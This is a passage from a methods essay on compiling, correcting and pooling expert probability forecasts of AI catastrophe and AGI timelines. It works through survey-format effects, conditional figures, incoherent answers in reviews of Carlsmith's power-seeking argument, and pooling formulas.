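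A compiler can avoid most of this by having the model only copy out the sentence that supports each entry and label it as a number, a probability word or neither. The compiler then converts the words using their own table, in the same way for every author, and leaves "neither" entries blank. This also prevents the model from filling a gap with its own estimate. Such estimates may be useful. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked models for the conditional probabilities in eighty existing networks and got better results than from random or uniform guesses. But these estimates belong in a separate row, under the model's name.

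Probabilities that an author states outright can also be wrong. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, another chapter of the same thesis, lists the probabilities in Carlsmith's argument as 80%, 95%, 40%, 65%, 50% and 65%, and gives the total as 5%. They multiply to 6.4%, and they are not the same six as in Carlsmith's report. The thesis cites a later model of the argument as their source. Multiplying each chain and comparing the product with the author's stated total takes a few seconds and catches mistakes like this one.

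### Percentages that are not probabilities

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the conditional trees study, published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer.

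*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* points out that the institute asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The experts were therefore forecasting vote shares rather than the probability of each scenario. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, for example, might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

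The blogger titotal, who helped to persuade the institute that this was an error, used an example along these lines. An expert thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, there is a 90% chance that the panel will say so, and if it isn't, there is a 20% chance that the panel will call it rapid anyway. The probability that the panel's verdict is "rapid" is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 36%

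So the expert's answer would be 36%, although the expert's probability of rapid progress is 23%. If the expert expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" in the first case and 20% in the second, the average vote share is again 36%, but the most likely share is 20%. An expert could reasonably give either number, depending on how the institute scores the answers. Some respondents probably ignored the wording and gave their own probability of rapid progress, and one later admitted doing so.

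A compiler could try to run the calculation backward. Call the reported average share *a*, the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid *h*, and the share who would choose it otherwise *f*. If everyone agrees about *h* and *f* and reports an average share, the implied probability of rapid progress is:

P(rapid) = (a − f) / (h − f)

The published *a* was 23%, coincidentally the same as the belief in titotal's example. If *h* is 90% and *f* is 20%, the implied probability is only 4%. If *h* stays at 90% and *f* is 10%, it is 16%, and if the panel would vote unanimously for the right answer, it is 23%. Nobody asked the experts for *h* or *f*, so this answer does not belong in a tree.

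By early December the institute had corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as a share of panelists. It had originally asked about the panel's votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count votes. A survey could get the benefits of both questions by asking respondents for their own probability first and the expected vote afterward.

A second problem with treating the answers as probabilities is that panelists had to choose the best match from three scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, robots in some homes make coffee and load the dishwasher, so someone who expected AI to make almost no progress would still have had to choose it. The share for "slow" therefore covers everything from stagnation to slightly beyond that scenario, and a compiler should label the branch with that range.

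### How the format changes the answer

People can give very different probabilities for the same clear question depending on the answer format. For a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college-educated members of the public about the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, participants filled in the blank in "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000). The median was then 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

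The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered more. Separating their effects would require one survey that gives the lightning example as a percentage and another that uses "1 in X" with everyday examples, such as the roll of a die. The institute also didn't run the comparison on experts. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the experts and superforecasters in its tournament, because the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect would be large. A tenfold change, for example, could turn an expert's 5% estimate into 0.5%.

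No multiplier can convert one format into the other, so a compiler should note which format each source used and avoid pooling the two as if only the respondents differed. All the entries in the two tables on Carlsmith's argument are percentages, so comparisons between those rows are fair in this respect, although the answers might have been lower overall in another format.

Questions about timing have a similar problem. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed a 2023 survey of AI researchers. One milestone in the survey was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents estimated the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

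For the first half, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. For the second half, the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. HLMI therefore becomes as likely as not in about 2043 or 2063, depending on the question format. The same effect appears across the survey's milestones, with people who are asked for probabilities by fixed years consistently seeming to expect later arrival.

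If a source used both formats, the compiler can turn all the answers into probabilities for the same years and average them. If it used only one, the range for each entry should allow for the difference between formats. For example, "50% by 2043" from someone who was naming a year could be entered as 30–50%.

### Dates and deadlines

Suppose an expert gives a milestone a 10% chance of happening by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100, and the tree needs the probability that it happens by 2070. The compiler has to draw a curve through the three points. This curve, called a cumulative distribution function, shows the probability that the milestone has happened by each year.

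The simplest method is to draw a straight line from 50% in 2050 to 90% in 2100, which gives 66% by 2070. It is usually better to assume a constant hazard rate, meaning that if the milestone hasn't happened yet, it has the same chance of happening in each remaining year. The probability that it hasn't happened falls from 50% to 10% over those 50 years, a factor of five. After 20 years it is 0.5 × (1/5)^(20/50) = 26%, so the probability by 2070 is 74%. The eight-point gap between the two methods is a fair first guess at the error.

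Earlier analyses of the AI researchers' survey instead fitted a Gamma distribution to each person's answers. This smooth curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. Some fits were poor. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted probability was above 99.9%, which is 777 times the odds the respondent gave.

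Adamczewski blames part of this on how the analysts measured the error of a fit. They minimized the squared difference between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's, which treats a change from 90% to 99.9% as less serious than one from 50% to 61%. A more suitable measure is the log loss, where *p* is each probability the respondent gave and *q* is the curve's value for the same year:

L = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

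This penalizes a curve heavily for being almost certain when the respondent was not. Adamczewski prefers a more flexible type of curve that passes through every point. The constant hazard method's curve also passes through every point, but it has corners.

These improvements hardly changed the survey's combined results, because most of the Gamma fits were acceptable. Bad fits are less likely to average out in a forecast tree with only a dozen experts, and they can't average out at all when a compiler reports individual rows. Epoch AI, a research group that used Gamma curves to fill gaps in a comparison of AI forecasts, warned readers that the results would misrepresent some of what the respondents believed. Compilers who fill gaps this way should mark the filled-in values, as Epoch AI did with italics.

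Averaging the years themselves does not work. In the same survey, the median number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

Sometimes the source gives only one date. If an expert gives an event probability *p* within *T* years, a constant hazard rate implies that the probability within *t* years is:

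P(within t years) = 1 − (1 − p)^(t/T)

Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong track records, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. The year 2100 was 78 years away and Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 was 48 years away, so the formula gives 1 − 0.75^(48/78) = 16% by 2070.

The assumption behind this is doubtful, because AI can't take over before anyone has built a sufficiently capable system. Another approach is to assume that the takeover risk grows in proportion to the probability of AGI. The same group gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years and a 73% chance by 2100. Assuming a constant hazard between those dates, the chance of AGI by 2070 is about 56%. The probability of takeover by 2070 is then 25% × 56/73, or 19%.

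Here a constant hazard gives the lower answer, but it can also put too much of the risk early. TD_Pilditch's Bayesian network, described earlier, gives an 11.2% chance of catastrophe by 2100, assuming someone builds AGI by 2070. A constant hazard from the early 2020s would imply about 7% by 2070, but the network gives 5.3% because its risk grows faster in the later decades. For a catastrophe that depends on an earlier milestone, the compiler should at least try both assumptions and use the two answers as a range.

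### Conditional answers

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI again in April and May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. If this happened at all, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

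One heading in the report gives 2050 as the median forecast for AGI and leaves out the condition. A reader could easily take this to mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. But the years assume that AGI arrives this century, so each probability has to be multiplied by 80%:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

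The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the date in the heading.

The 40% is itself an approximation, because it multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers. To see why this matters, take three experts:

| Expert | AGI by 2100 | AGI by 2050, if by 2100 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |

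The medians of the first two columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2050 is 25%. Multiplying the medians would give the exact answer if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions, so that the same person was in the middle each time. This may be roughly true of LEAP, since people who are confident that AGI will arrive probably also expect it sooner. A compiler who has the individual answers should multiply each person's answers, then take the median of the results.

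These are probabilities, unlike the 2025 vote shares, but they are about the panel's verdict. An expert who expects persistent disagreement about whether AGI has arrived would give a lower probability for the verdict than for AGI itself.

One published summary made a more serious mistake with Samotsvety's forecasts. The group gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops AGI by 2070, and a 25% chance of a misaligned takeover by 2100 without assuming that AGI would arrive. The summary divided the second figure by the first (25/38 = 66%) despite their different conditions, and concluded that takeover accounted for about two thirds of the total risk from AI.

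A commenter pointed out the error and made the two figures more comparable by using the group's 81% chance of transformative AI by 2100. If a takeover requires transformative AI, its probability given such AI is 0.25 / 0.81 = 31%, which is 82% of the 38%. The comparison is still inexact because the 31% is conditional on transformative AI by 2100 and the 38% on AGI by 2070. The 25% is also partly conditional, because the question excluded worlds in which some other catastrophe happened before APS systems arrived. If the chance of such a catastrophe was 5%, the overall probability of takeover would be just under 24%.

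To convert the 38% into an overall probability, a compiler has to multiply it by the chance of AGI by 2070. Using the interpolated 56% gives 21%. The overall probability must be at least this high, because AGI could also arrive after 2070 and cause a catastrophe then.

Writing each entry in full, with the condition and both dates, before using it helps avoid such confusion. For example, "P(AI catastrophe | AGI by 2070) = 38%" is hard to mistake for "P(misaligned takeover by 2100 | no earlier catastrophe) = 25%".

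### When the definitions differ

The sources so far have used several names for advanced AI, and the differences between them are not just verbal.

| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| APS systems (Carlsmith) | AI can outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, can plan and understands what power would let it do |
| AGI (LEAP, 2026) | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labor |
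| AGI (Samotsvety) | AI transforms the world about as profoundly as cheap, full substitutes for human labor would |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers |

Even a single source can be inconsistent. A footnote in the LEAP report describes the AGI milestone as AI outperforming "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The compiler should look for the wording that respondents saw.

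To convert an estimate for one milestone into an estimate for another, the compiler needs two more probabilities:

P(APS) = P(APS | AGI) × P(AGI) + P(APS | no AGI) × P(no AGI)

For example, LEAP's figures imply a 60% chance of AGI by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A constant hazard between those years gives about 64% by 2070. A system that met LEAP's definition of AGI would probably count as an APS system, but it might not, because beating nine professionals out of ten is easier than beating the best. APS systems could also arrive without AGI, since they don't have to be good at every job. If the probability of APS systems by 2070 is 85–98% with AGI and 10–50% without it, the overall probability is between 58% and 81%. Carlsmith's 65% in 2021 is toward the low end of that range.

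The bridging probabilities are the compiler's own guesses, and logic is not always a reliable guide to them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but did not reach a 50% chance of full automation of labor until 2116. Yet if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to automate all or nearly all occupations too. The two sets of questions also differed in format. Respondents considered several specific occupations before the question about all of them, and only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, a compiler who inferred one answer from the other would have mispredicted the respondents' answer by decades.

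Adamczewski treats HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and combines the answers with equal weight. That gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. One argument for combining them is that people otherwise choose the figure they prefer. Of seven recent papers that cited either result, six mentioned only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one. In a forecast tree, it is safer to calculate the result separately for each wording, because the gap between the two sets of answers is a large part of the uncertainty.

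Converting an answer to one question into an answer to another is more reliable when the same people have answered both. Samotsvety's forecasters gave 81% to transformative AI by 2100 and 73% to AGI by 2100, so swapping one for the other would change the estimate by only 8 points, even though the first question also assumed no earlier catastrophe.

A compiler can decide whether to keep an entry by varying the bridging probabilities over their plausible range and comparing the effect with the disagreement among the experts. The LEAP entry moves by 23 points, whereas Wallace and the anonymous engineer are 80 points apart on timelines, so the entry is worth keeping. Other answers clearly fail this test. In the same 2026 survey, for example, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture as a "technology of the millennium". To derive a probability of APS systems from that,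 a compiler would have to guess how often such systems would have that much impact and how often AI could have that impact without them. The result would mostly reflect the compiler's opinions, so the entry should be dropped.

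## Handling missing, vague and contradictory entries

Even when everyone answers the same questions, some answers are unusable as they stand. The two tables on Carlsmith's argument have 33 rows, 27 of which have a number in every column. In 21 of those, the six answers multiply to the overall probability, allowing for rounding and a few gaps of up to about a tenth. Most of these 21 people probably got the total by multiplying, so the match doesn't show that they checked their answers against an independent estimate. The compiler must decide how to handle the other twelve rows, as well as one of the 21, which has an overall probability of zero.

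### Blanks, bounds and ambiguous answers

The faults within single cells fall into five kinds:

| Fault | Examples |
|---|---|
| Skipped | Wallace has "N/A" for catastrophe. Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, has "N/A" for alignment difficulty, and Superforecaster Non-expert #8 has "No answer". |
| Bounded | Anonymous 2 has "<<1%" for disempowerment and "<.001%" overall. Non-expert #3 has "Less than 1%" overall. |
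| Ambiguous | Non-expert #10 has "20% or around 0%" overall. Non-expert #8 has "<.5% or 5%" for catastrophe. |
| Rounded to zero | Expert #2 has 0.0% for disempowerment and overall. |
| Merged | Soares has one 95% for high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe together, and nothing for incentives. |

The best way to fix a missing, vague or contradictory entry is to ask the person again, or at least to read their review, since 29 of the 33 are public. If that doesn't resolve the problem, the compiler can drop the whole row, drop only the cell, fill in a number or carry a range through the calculation.

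Dropping incomplete rows assumes that people who leave gaps have much the same views as people who don't. This is false among Carlsmith's reviewers. Wallace, Soares and Anonymous 2 have incomplete rows, and they include the most pessimistic reviewer and one of the two most optimistic. Without them, the mean overall probability falls from 16.8% to 13.6%, while the median rises from 2.75% to 3.5%.

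Dropping only the cell keeps more of the data, but each column then covers a slightly different group of people. It can also discard usable information. Non-expert #8 answered "Less than .5%" on disempowerment, and because spreadsheet formulas ignore text, the published median of 13.5% covers only the other 20 superforecasters. A median depends only on the order of the answers, and anything below 0.5% belongs near the bottom of this column, so the compiler can include this answer without guessing the exact number. Including it lowers the median to 12%.

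Filling in a number is reasonable when the number hardly matters, as in Wallace's case. His first five answers multiply to 1.7%:

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.0171

Wallace gave 2% overall. If he got this by multiplying and rounding, the total before rounding was at least 1.5%, so his missing probability for the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, was at least 0.015 / 0.0171, or 88%. An alternative is to fill the gap with the mean of the other reviewers' usable answers, which is 84%. This gives a total of 1.4%, but assumes Wallace resembles them on this question. The choice of method barely affects the result here, but it would matter much more if the blank were in the disempowerment column, where the answers run from 0.5% to 95% even without Anonymous 2.

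For bounded answers, the compiler can multiply the limits. Anonymous 2 gave 50% for incentives, "<<1%" for disempowerment and "<<.1%" for catastrophe. Setting the other three premises to 100% gives the highest possible total:

0.50 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000005, or 0.0005%

This is consistent with the "<.001%" in the last column, and the blank for alignment difficulty doesn't matter much. The answer on catastrophe is more worrying, because Carlsmith suspects that Anonymous 2 misunderstood the premise, perhaps by giving the overall chance of a catastrophe instead of the chance that disempowerment would count as one. If so, the probability of the last premise could be anything up to 100%, and the upper limit on the product rises a thousandfold to 0.5%.

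If the compiler averages log-odds, a single zero makes the whole group's answer zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Six other cells in the superforecasters' table contain 100%, which causes the same problem in the opposite direction. Expert #2's 0.0% on disempowerment might be rounded, so a compiler could treat it as a range from zero to 0.05% and try several values. Changing it from 0.05% to 0.0001% has no visible effect on the ordinary average of the superforecasters' answers, but it reduces the odds by about a quarter when the compiler averages log-odds.

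The other answers in a forecaster's row often help to interpret an ambiguous one. Non-expert #10 gave an answer with two numbers, "around 0%" and 20%. This forecaster's six answers multiply to 0.0002%, which fits "around 0%". The 20% is the same as their answer on the last premise, so it may be the probability of catastrophe given the earlier premises. Averaging the two readings would give about 10%, which matches neither and is roughly 45,000 times the product.

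Soares's single 95% for the last three premises combined is harder to use. Splitting it evenly would give about 98% for each premise, but he may not have thought they were equally likely. Merging everyone else's answers to match is safer, though it loses the detail in their rows. For example, Carlsmith's last three premises multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 25%, which can be roughly compared with Soares's 95%. The comparison isn't exact, because Soares assumed only timelines and alignment difficulty, whereas Carlsmith also assumed strong incentives.

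Soares's overall entry is ">77%". *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* explains that the product of his three premise probabilities, 77%, seemed a bit low to him, partly because it left out catastrophes that don't satisfy all three premises. A compiler who wants the probability that all the premises are true should therefore use 77%, or the 69% from his six-premise version. One who wants the total risk from power-seeking AI should treat 77% as a minimum.

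Compilers should keep the original answer in the file, however they decide to treat it. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, explains that Good Judgment's data originally listed several of Non-expert #8's answers as 0.01%. After reading the review, Carlsmith replaced them with "No answer", "Less than .5%", "<.5% or 5%" and "Well below .5%". This was a clear improvement, because an entry of 0.01% for alignment difficulty would have attributed to someone who hadn't answered the strong opinion that safe systems were almost certainly not much harder to build than dangerous ones. It would also have lowered the superforecasters' mean on that premise from 51% to 49%.

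### When a person's answers contradict their own total

Six of the complete rows have an overall probability that clearly differs from the product of the six premises:

| Respondent | Product of the six answers | Overall probability given |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecaster Expert #4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster Expert #9 | 0.41% | 15% |
| Superforecaster Expert #10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
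| Superforecaster Non-expert #1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster Non-expert #6 | 16% | 12% |

Carlsmith's editing may account for part of Expert #10's contradiction. This forecaster gave two sets of answers, for two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them because they were distorting the medians. But the product of two averages usually differs from the average of two products. Suppose one set has two steps at 90%, which multiply to 81%, and the other has both steps at 10%, which multiply to 1%. The average total is 41%, but multiplying the average steps gives 50% × 50% = 25%. Averaging can explain only some of Expert #10's gap, because no two sets of answers with the published averages could have products averaging more than about 0.03%. Keeping the two sets as separate rows, each with half the usual weight, would have avoided the error from averaging.

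In five of the six rows, the direct estimate is higher than the product. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this pattern, but the direct estimates may also include catastrophes that the premises don't cover. To explain the whole gap, such catastrophes would have to make up a third of the total risk for Kokotajlo, which is possible, but 97% for Expert #9 and more than 99.8% for Expert #4. Carlsmith told Soares that he didn't think such catastrophes accounted for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

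Multiplying a forecaster's answers in order can narrow down which answer is wrong, which the size of the contradiction can't do. Expert #4's first four answers multiply to 2.4%, so the overall estimate of 5% that all six premises are true would be too high even if this forecaster was certain about the last two. Expert #9's first four answers multiply to 27%, so an overall estimate of 15% would require the last two to multiply to 55%. This forecaster's last two answers, 15% and 10%, multiply to 1.5%.

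In both rows the overall probability also equals the answer on disempowerment. Perhaps these forecasters gave their overall chance of disempowerment in that column and forgot about the conditions. That would explain some of Expert #9's answers, since a 15% overall chance of disempowerment corresponds to a 55% chance given the first four premises. But it wouldn't explain the 10% on the last premise, because a 15% chance of catastrophe would require every case of disempowerment to count as a catastrophe. It can't explain Expert #4's answers, because a 5% overall chance of disempowerment can't follow from events that have only a 2.4% chance of happening.

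Good Judgment added a survey question that can help here. It asked forecasters to compare their product with their direct probability of a catastrophe "from worlds where all of 1-6 are true". This wording excludes other routes to catastrophe, so a forecaster who said the direct number was higher would be reporting a real inconsistency. A compiler can look for Expert #9's answer in their public review, but would have to ask Good Judgment for Expert #4's because that expert declined to publish.

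If the person has seen both their direct estimate and the product of their answers, and still prefers the direct estimate, the compiler should use it for the final outcome. This seems to be Kokotajlo's position. His main objections to the report include the multiple-stage fallacy and the case for deferring at least slightly to pessimists, either of which could justify a total above the product. His six answers are still useful for showing where he disagrees with others, but they understate how worried he is. They imply a 57% chance of catastrophe if APS systems become feasible, while his direct estimate of 65% implies 84%.

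The product is the better choice when the direct number seems to answer a different question, as with Non-expert #10's 20%, or when someone gave detailed reasons for each premise and none for the total. For Experts #4 and #9, the numbers alone aren't enough to decide which to use. Replacing just these two direct estimates with the products lowers the mean overall probability from 2.6% to 1.5% among the eighteen superforecasters who gave a plain number for it. Unless somebody can ask the two forecasters, the compiler should report both results.

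### Finding the nearest coherent forecast

Sometimes no reading of the answers removes a contradiction, and the tree still needs coherent numbers. Osherson and Vardi proposed what they call the coherent approximation principle, which is to change the answers as little as possible while making them obey the rules of probability. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, describe a fast way to apply it. The procedure is as follows:

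1. List every probability that anyone gave, with the event it refers to. If someone left an event blank, there is nothing to list.
2. Write down the rules that connect the events. For example, exclusive branches that cover every possibility sum to 1, and two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.
3. Among all the sets of probabilities that obey the rules, choose the one with the smallest total squared difference from the answers on the list.

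If *q* stands for each original answer and *p* for its replacement, the last step minimizes Σ (p − q)².

Suppose an expert gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to three mutually exclusive branches that cover every possibility. These sum to 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. The correction with the smallest sum of squared changes subtracts 0.2 / 3 = 0.067 from each branch, leaving 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133. Many compilers would instead divide each number by 1.2, which gives 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167.

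For several people, the same procedure merges their answers and repairs them at once. If everyone is coherent and answers the same questions, the result is the ordinary average. Its advantage over averaging is that it can cope with blanks, as an example from Predd and colleagues shows:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 60% | – | 67.5% |
| B | 20% | – | 0% | 10% |
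| A and B | – | 40% | 0% | 20% |

Each expert's estimates are coherent, but the averages are not, because they give "A and B" a higher probability than B, which is impossible. The nearest coherent set of probabilities raises B to 15%, lowers "A and B" to 15%, and leaves A at 67.5%. Predd and colleagues consider blanks useful because they let experts reserve probabilities for expressing uncertainty and skip questions they don't know enough to answer.

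The repair also guarantees a better Brier score, though the repaired forecast may still be poor. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, counting 1 for events that occurred and 0 for those that didn't, so lower is better. If the first of the three branches happens, the original forecast scores 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.360 and the repaired one scores 0.347. The improvement is the same 0.013 if the second branch happens (0.760 to 0.747) or the third (1.160 to 1.147).

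Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. In this example the distance is 3 × 0.067² = 0.013, the same as the improvement in the score. They cite a more general theorem by Predd and colleagues, which covers any scoring rule that rewards people for reporting their true probabilities. Each such rule has a matching measure of distance, and the nearest coherent forecast by that measure always improves the score by at least that distance.

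The guarantee applies only if the distance measure matches the score. Dividing by 1.2 doesn't minimize the distance that matches the Brier score, and if the first branch happens, it worsens the score from 0.360 to 0.389.

Predd and colleagues reanalyzed forecasts from 160 people about stocks, the economy, two basketball games, and house prices and pollution in Houston. Each person had given probabilities for 34 events, including combinations such as "A and B". For the stock forecasts, the average Brier score was 0.309 originally, 0.286 with ordinary averaging, 0.273 after repairing each person's answers separately, and 0.245 after merging and repairing everyone's answers together. The order was similar for the other subjects, except that ordinary averaging did better than separate repair.

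The theory guarantees that repair lowers the Brier score, so only the size of these gains is evidence. The researchers also used a measure without that guarantee, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that didn't. Repairing each person's answers separately improved this measure in all five data sets. Merging everyone's answers as well did better than separate repair in only one. This is good evidence for removing contradictions within a person's answers, but weaker evidence for merging different people's answers the same way.

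### Does the order matter?

A compiler could repair each person's answers before merging them, or merge first and repair the result. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, shows that both orders give the same result if the repair matches the merging formula. The least-squares repair matches the ordinary average, and rescaling matches the geometric average, which multiplies powers of people's probabilities for each branch and then rescales the products to sum to 1.

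He gives the example of two experts on influenza. Amira gives 50% to the next pandemic arriving in 2019 and 10% to it not doing so, and Benito gives 20% and 60%. Suppose Amira's weight is 40% and Benito's is 60%:

| Method | Repair, then merge | Merge, then repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the ordinary average | 46% | 46% |
| Rescaling with the geometric average | 50% | 50% |
| Rescaling with the ordinary average | 48% | 44% |

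The last combination is the one where the order matters, and it is probably the most common in spreadsheets because both operations are easy. Pettigrew proves that, within a large family of distance measures, only squared distance always gives the same result in either order when combined with the ordinary average. For the geometric average, only the distance behind rescaling does so, provided the compiler measures from the repaired forecast to the original.

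Pettigrew sees little reason to merge first just because people have thought about each branch separately and never compared them. He argues that this separation caused the contradiction, so there is no obvious reason to prolong it. A compiler who uses a matching pair doesn't need to decide whether to merge first.

Matching still leaves a choice between the pairs. For catastrophes, the least-squares repair has a serious drawback, because it can reduce a small probability to zero. If an expert gives three branches 90%, 35% and 5%, subtracting the same amount from each would make the last one negative, so the nearest coherent answer is 77.5%, 22.5% and 0%. Rescaling gives 69%, 27% and 4%. If the smallest branch matters most, rescaling is usually safer, even though it loses the guarantee about the Brier score.

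### Repairing a whole row

To apply the principle to the contradictory rows, the compiler must first convert the conditional answers into probabilities of events. Multiplying expert #9's answers in sequence gives 90%, 72%, 68%, 27%, 4.1% and 0.41%, and the expert's direct estimate of 15% is a second estimate for the last event. The only constraint is that the probability can't rise along the path, since each event requires all the earlier ones.

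The table below uses squared distance and binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, an alternative that Hess and Levine discuss. The divergence is the distance D from the value-of-information formula, with the repaired probability replacing the new one and the original answer replacing the old one. It is much more sensitive than squared distance to differences between small probabilities. The two measures have different units, so the incoherence figures can only be compared within a column.

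| Respondent | Repaired total, squared distance | Incoherence | Repaired total, Kullback–Leibler | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% | 0.031 | 50% | 0.064 |
| Expert #9 | 6.5% | 0.012 | 2.6% | 0.113 |
| Expert #4 | 1.7% | 0.002 | 0.16% | 0.048 |

The two measures agree about Kokotajlo but differ by a factor of ten for Expert #4. They also disagree about whether Kokotajlo or Expert #9 is the most incoherent, which matters when giving coherent respondents more weight. Both rank Expert #4, whose direct estimate is 700 times the product, as the least incoherent of the three. Neither measure is a good substitute for the ratio of the two totals.

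The repaired rows can also contain opinions that the forecaster clearly didn't hold. To reach 6.5%, the squared-distance repair raises Expert #9's probability for the last premise from 10% to 100%, and the Kullback–Leibler repair raises it to 64%. Both repairs reverse the expert's view that disempowerment would probably not be an existential catastrophe.

Another weakness is that the answer depends on how many overlapping events the compiler lists. If the list contains only Expert #9's two totals, the squared-distance result is their average, 7.7%, instead of 6.5%. Hess and Levine argue that a method for merging individually coherent experts should be free of this flaw, a property they call content invariance. If a meteorologist has already given a 70% chance of clouds, adding that there is a 30% chance of no clouds provides no new information and should not change the forecast.

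Pettigrew gives an example in which the ordinary average passes this test and the geometric average fails. Two experts give coherent probabilities for three exclusive branches. The first gives 20%, 30% and 50%, and the second gives 60%, 30% and 10%. With equal weights, the geometric average gives the first two branches a combined probability of 74.3%. If the experts also state their totals for those two branches, 50% and 90%, the nearest coherent forecast, using the distance that corresponds to geometric averaging, gives 72.8%. The ordinary average gives 70% in both cases.

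Pettigrew's analysis also assumes that the numbers record what people really believe, undistorted by how they were asked, which is often false for survey answers. If Expert #9 misread the question about disempowerment, the nearest coherent forecast is close to a mistake, and no choice of distance measure will recover what the forecaster meant. Automatic repair is fine for branches that sum to 105%. When it would move an answer from 10% to 100%, the compiler should ask the forecaster or, if that is impossible, carry the product and the direct estimate separately through the rest of the calculation.

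## Combining several people's numbers for one event

Carlsmith and nine of his reviewers gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's six answers gives ten probabilities for the same event, that all six premises are true by 2070:

| Person | Product of the six answers |
|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% |
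| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| Nanda | 9.0% |
| Levinstein | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 30.0% |
| Kokotajlo | 43.5% |

The highest estimate is about two million times the lowest. A pooling rule is a formula that combines such estimates into one probability, and the four most common rules give results from 1.4% to 10.6% here. These results are calculated by weighting everyone equally and pooling their totals rather than their answers to each premise. They also use Kokotajlo's product, and using his direct estimate of 65% instead would raise the highest result to 12.7%.

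### The formulas

Suppose *n* people give an event the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ. Write P for the pooled probability.

- The linear pool is the ordinary mean: P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle answer, or the mean of the middle two if *n* is even.
- The geometric mean of probabilities is the *n*th root of their product: P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).
- The log-odds pool is the mean of everyone's log-odds, converted back to a probability: ln(P / (1 − P)) = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)). Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the same answer.

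For example, suppose four people give forecasts of 10%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The odds are 0.111, 0.429, 0.667 and 9, which multiply to 0.286. The fourth root is 0.731, which converts back to a log-odds pool of 0.731 / 1.731 = 42%. The mean is 42.5%, the median is 35% and the geometric mean of probabilities is 32%.

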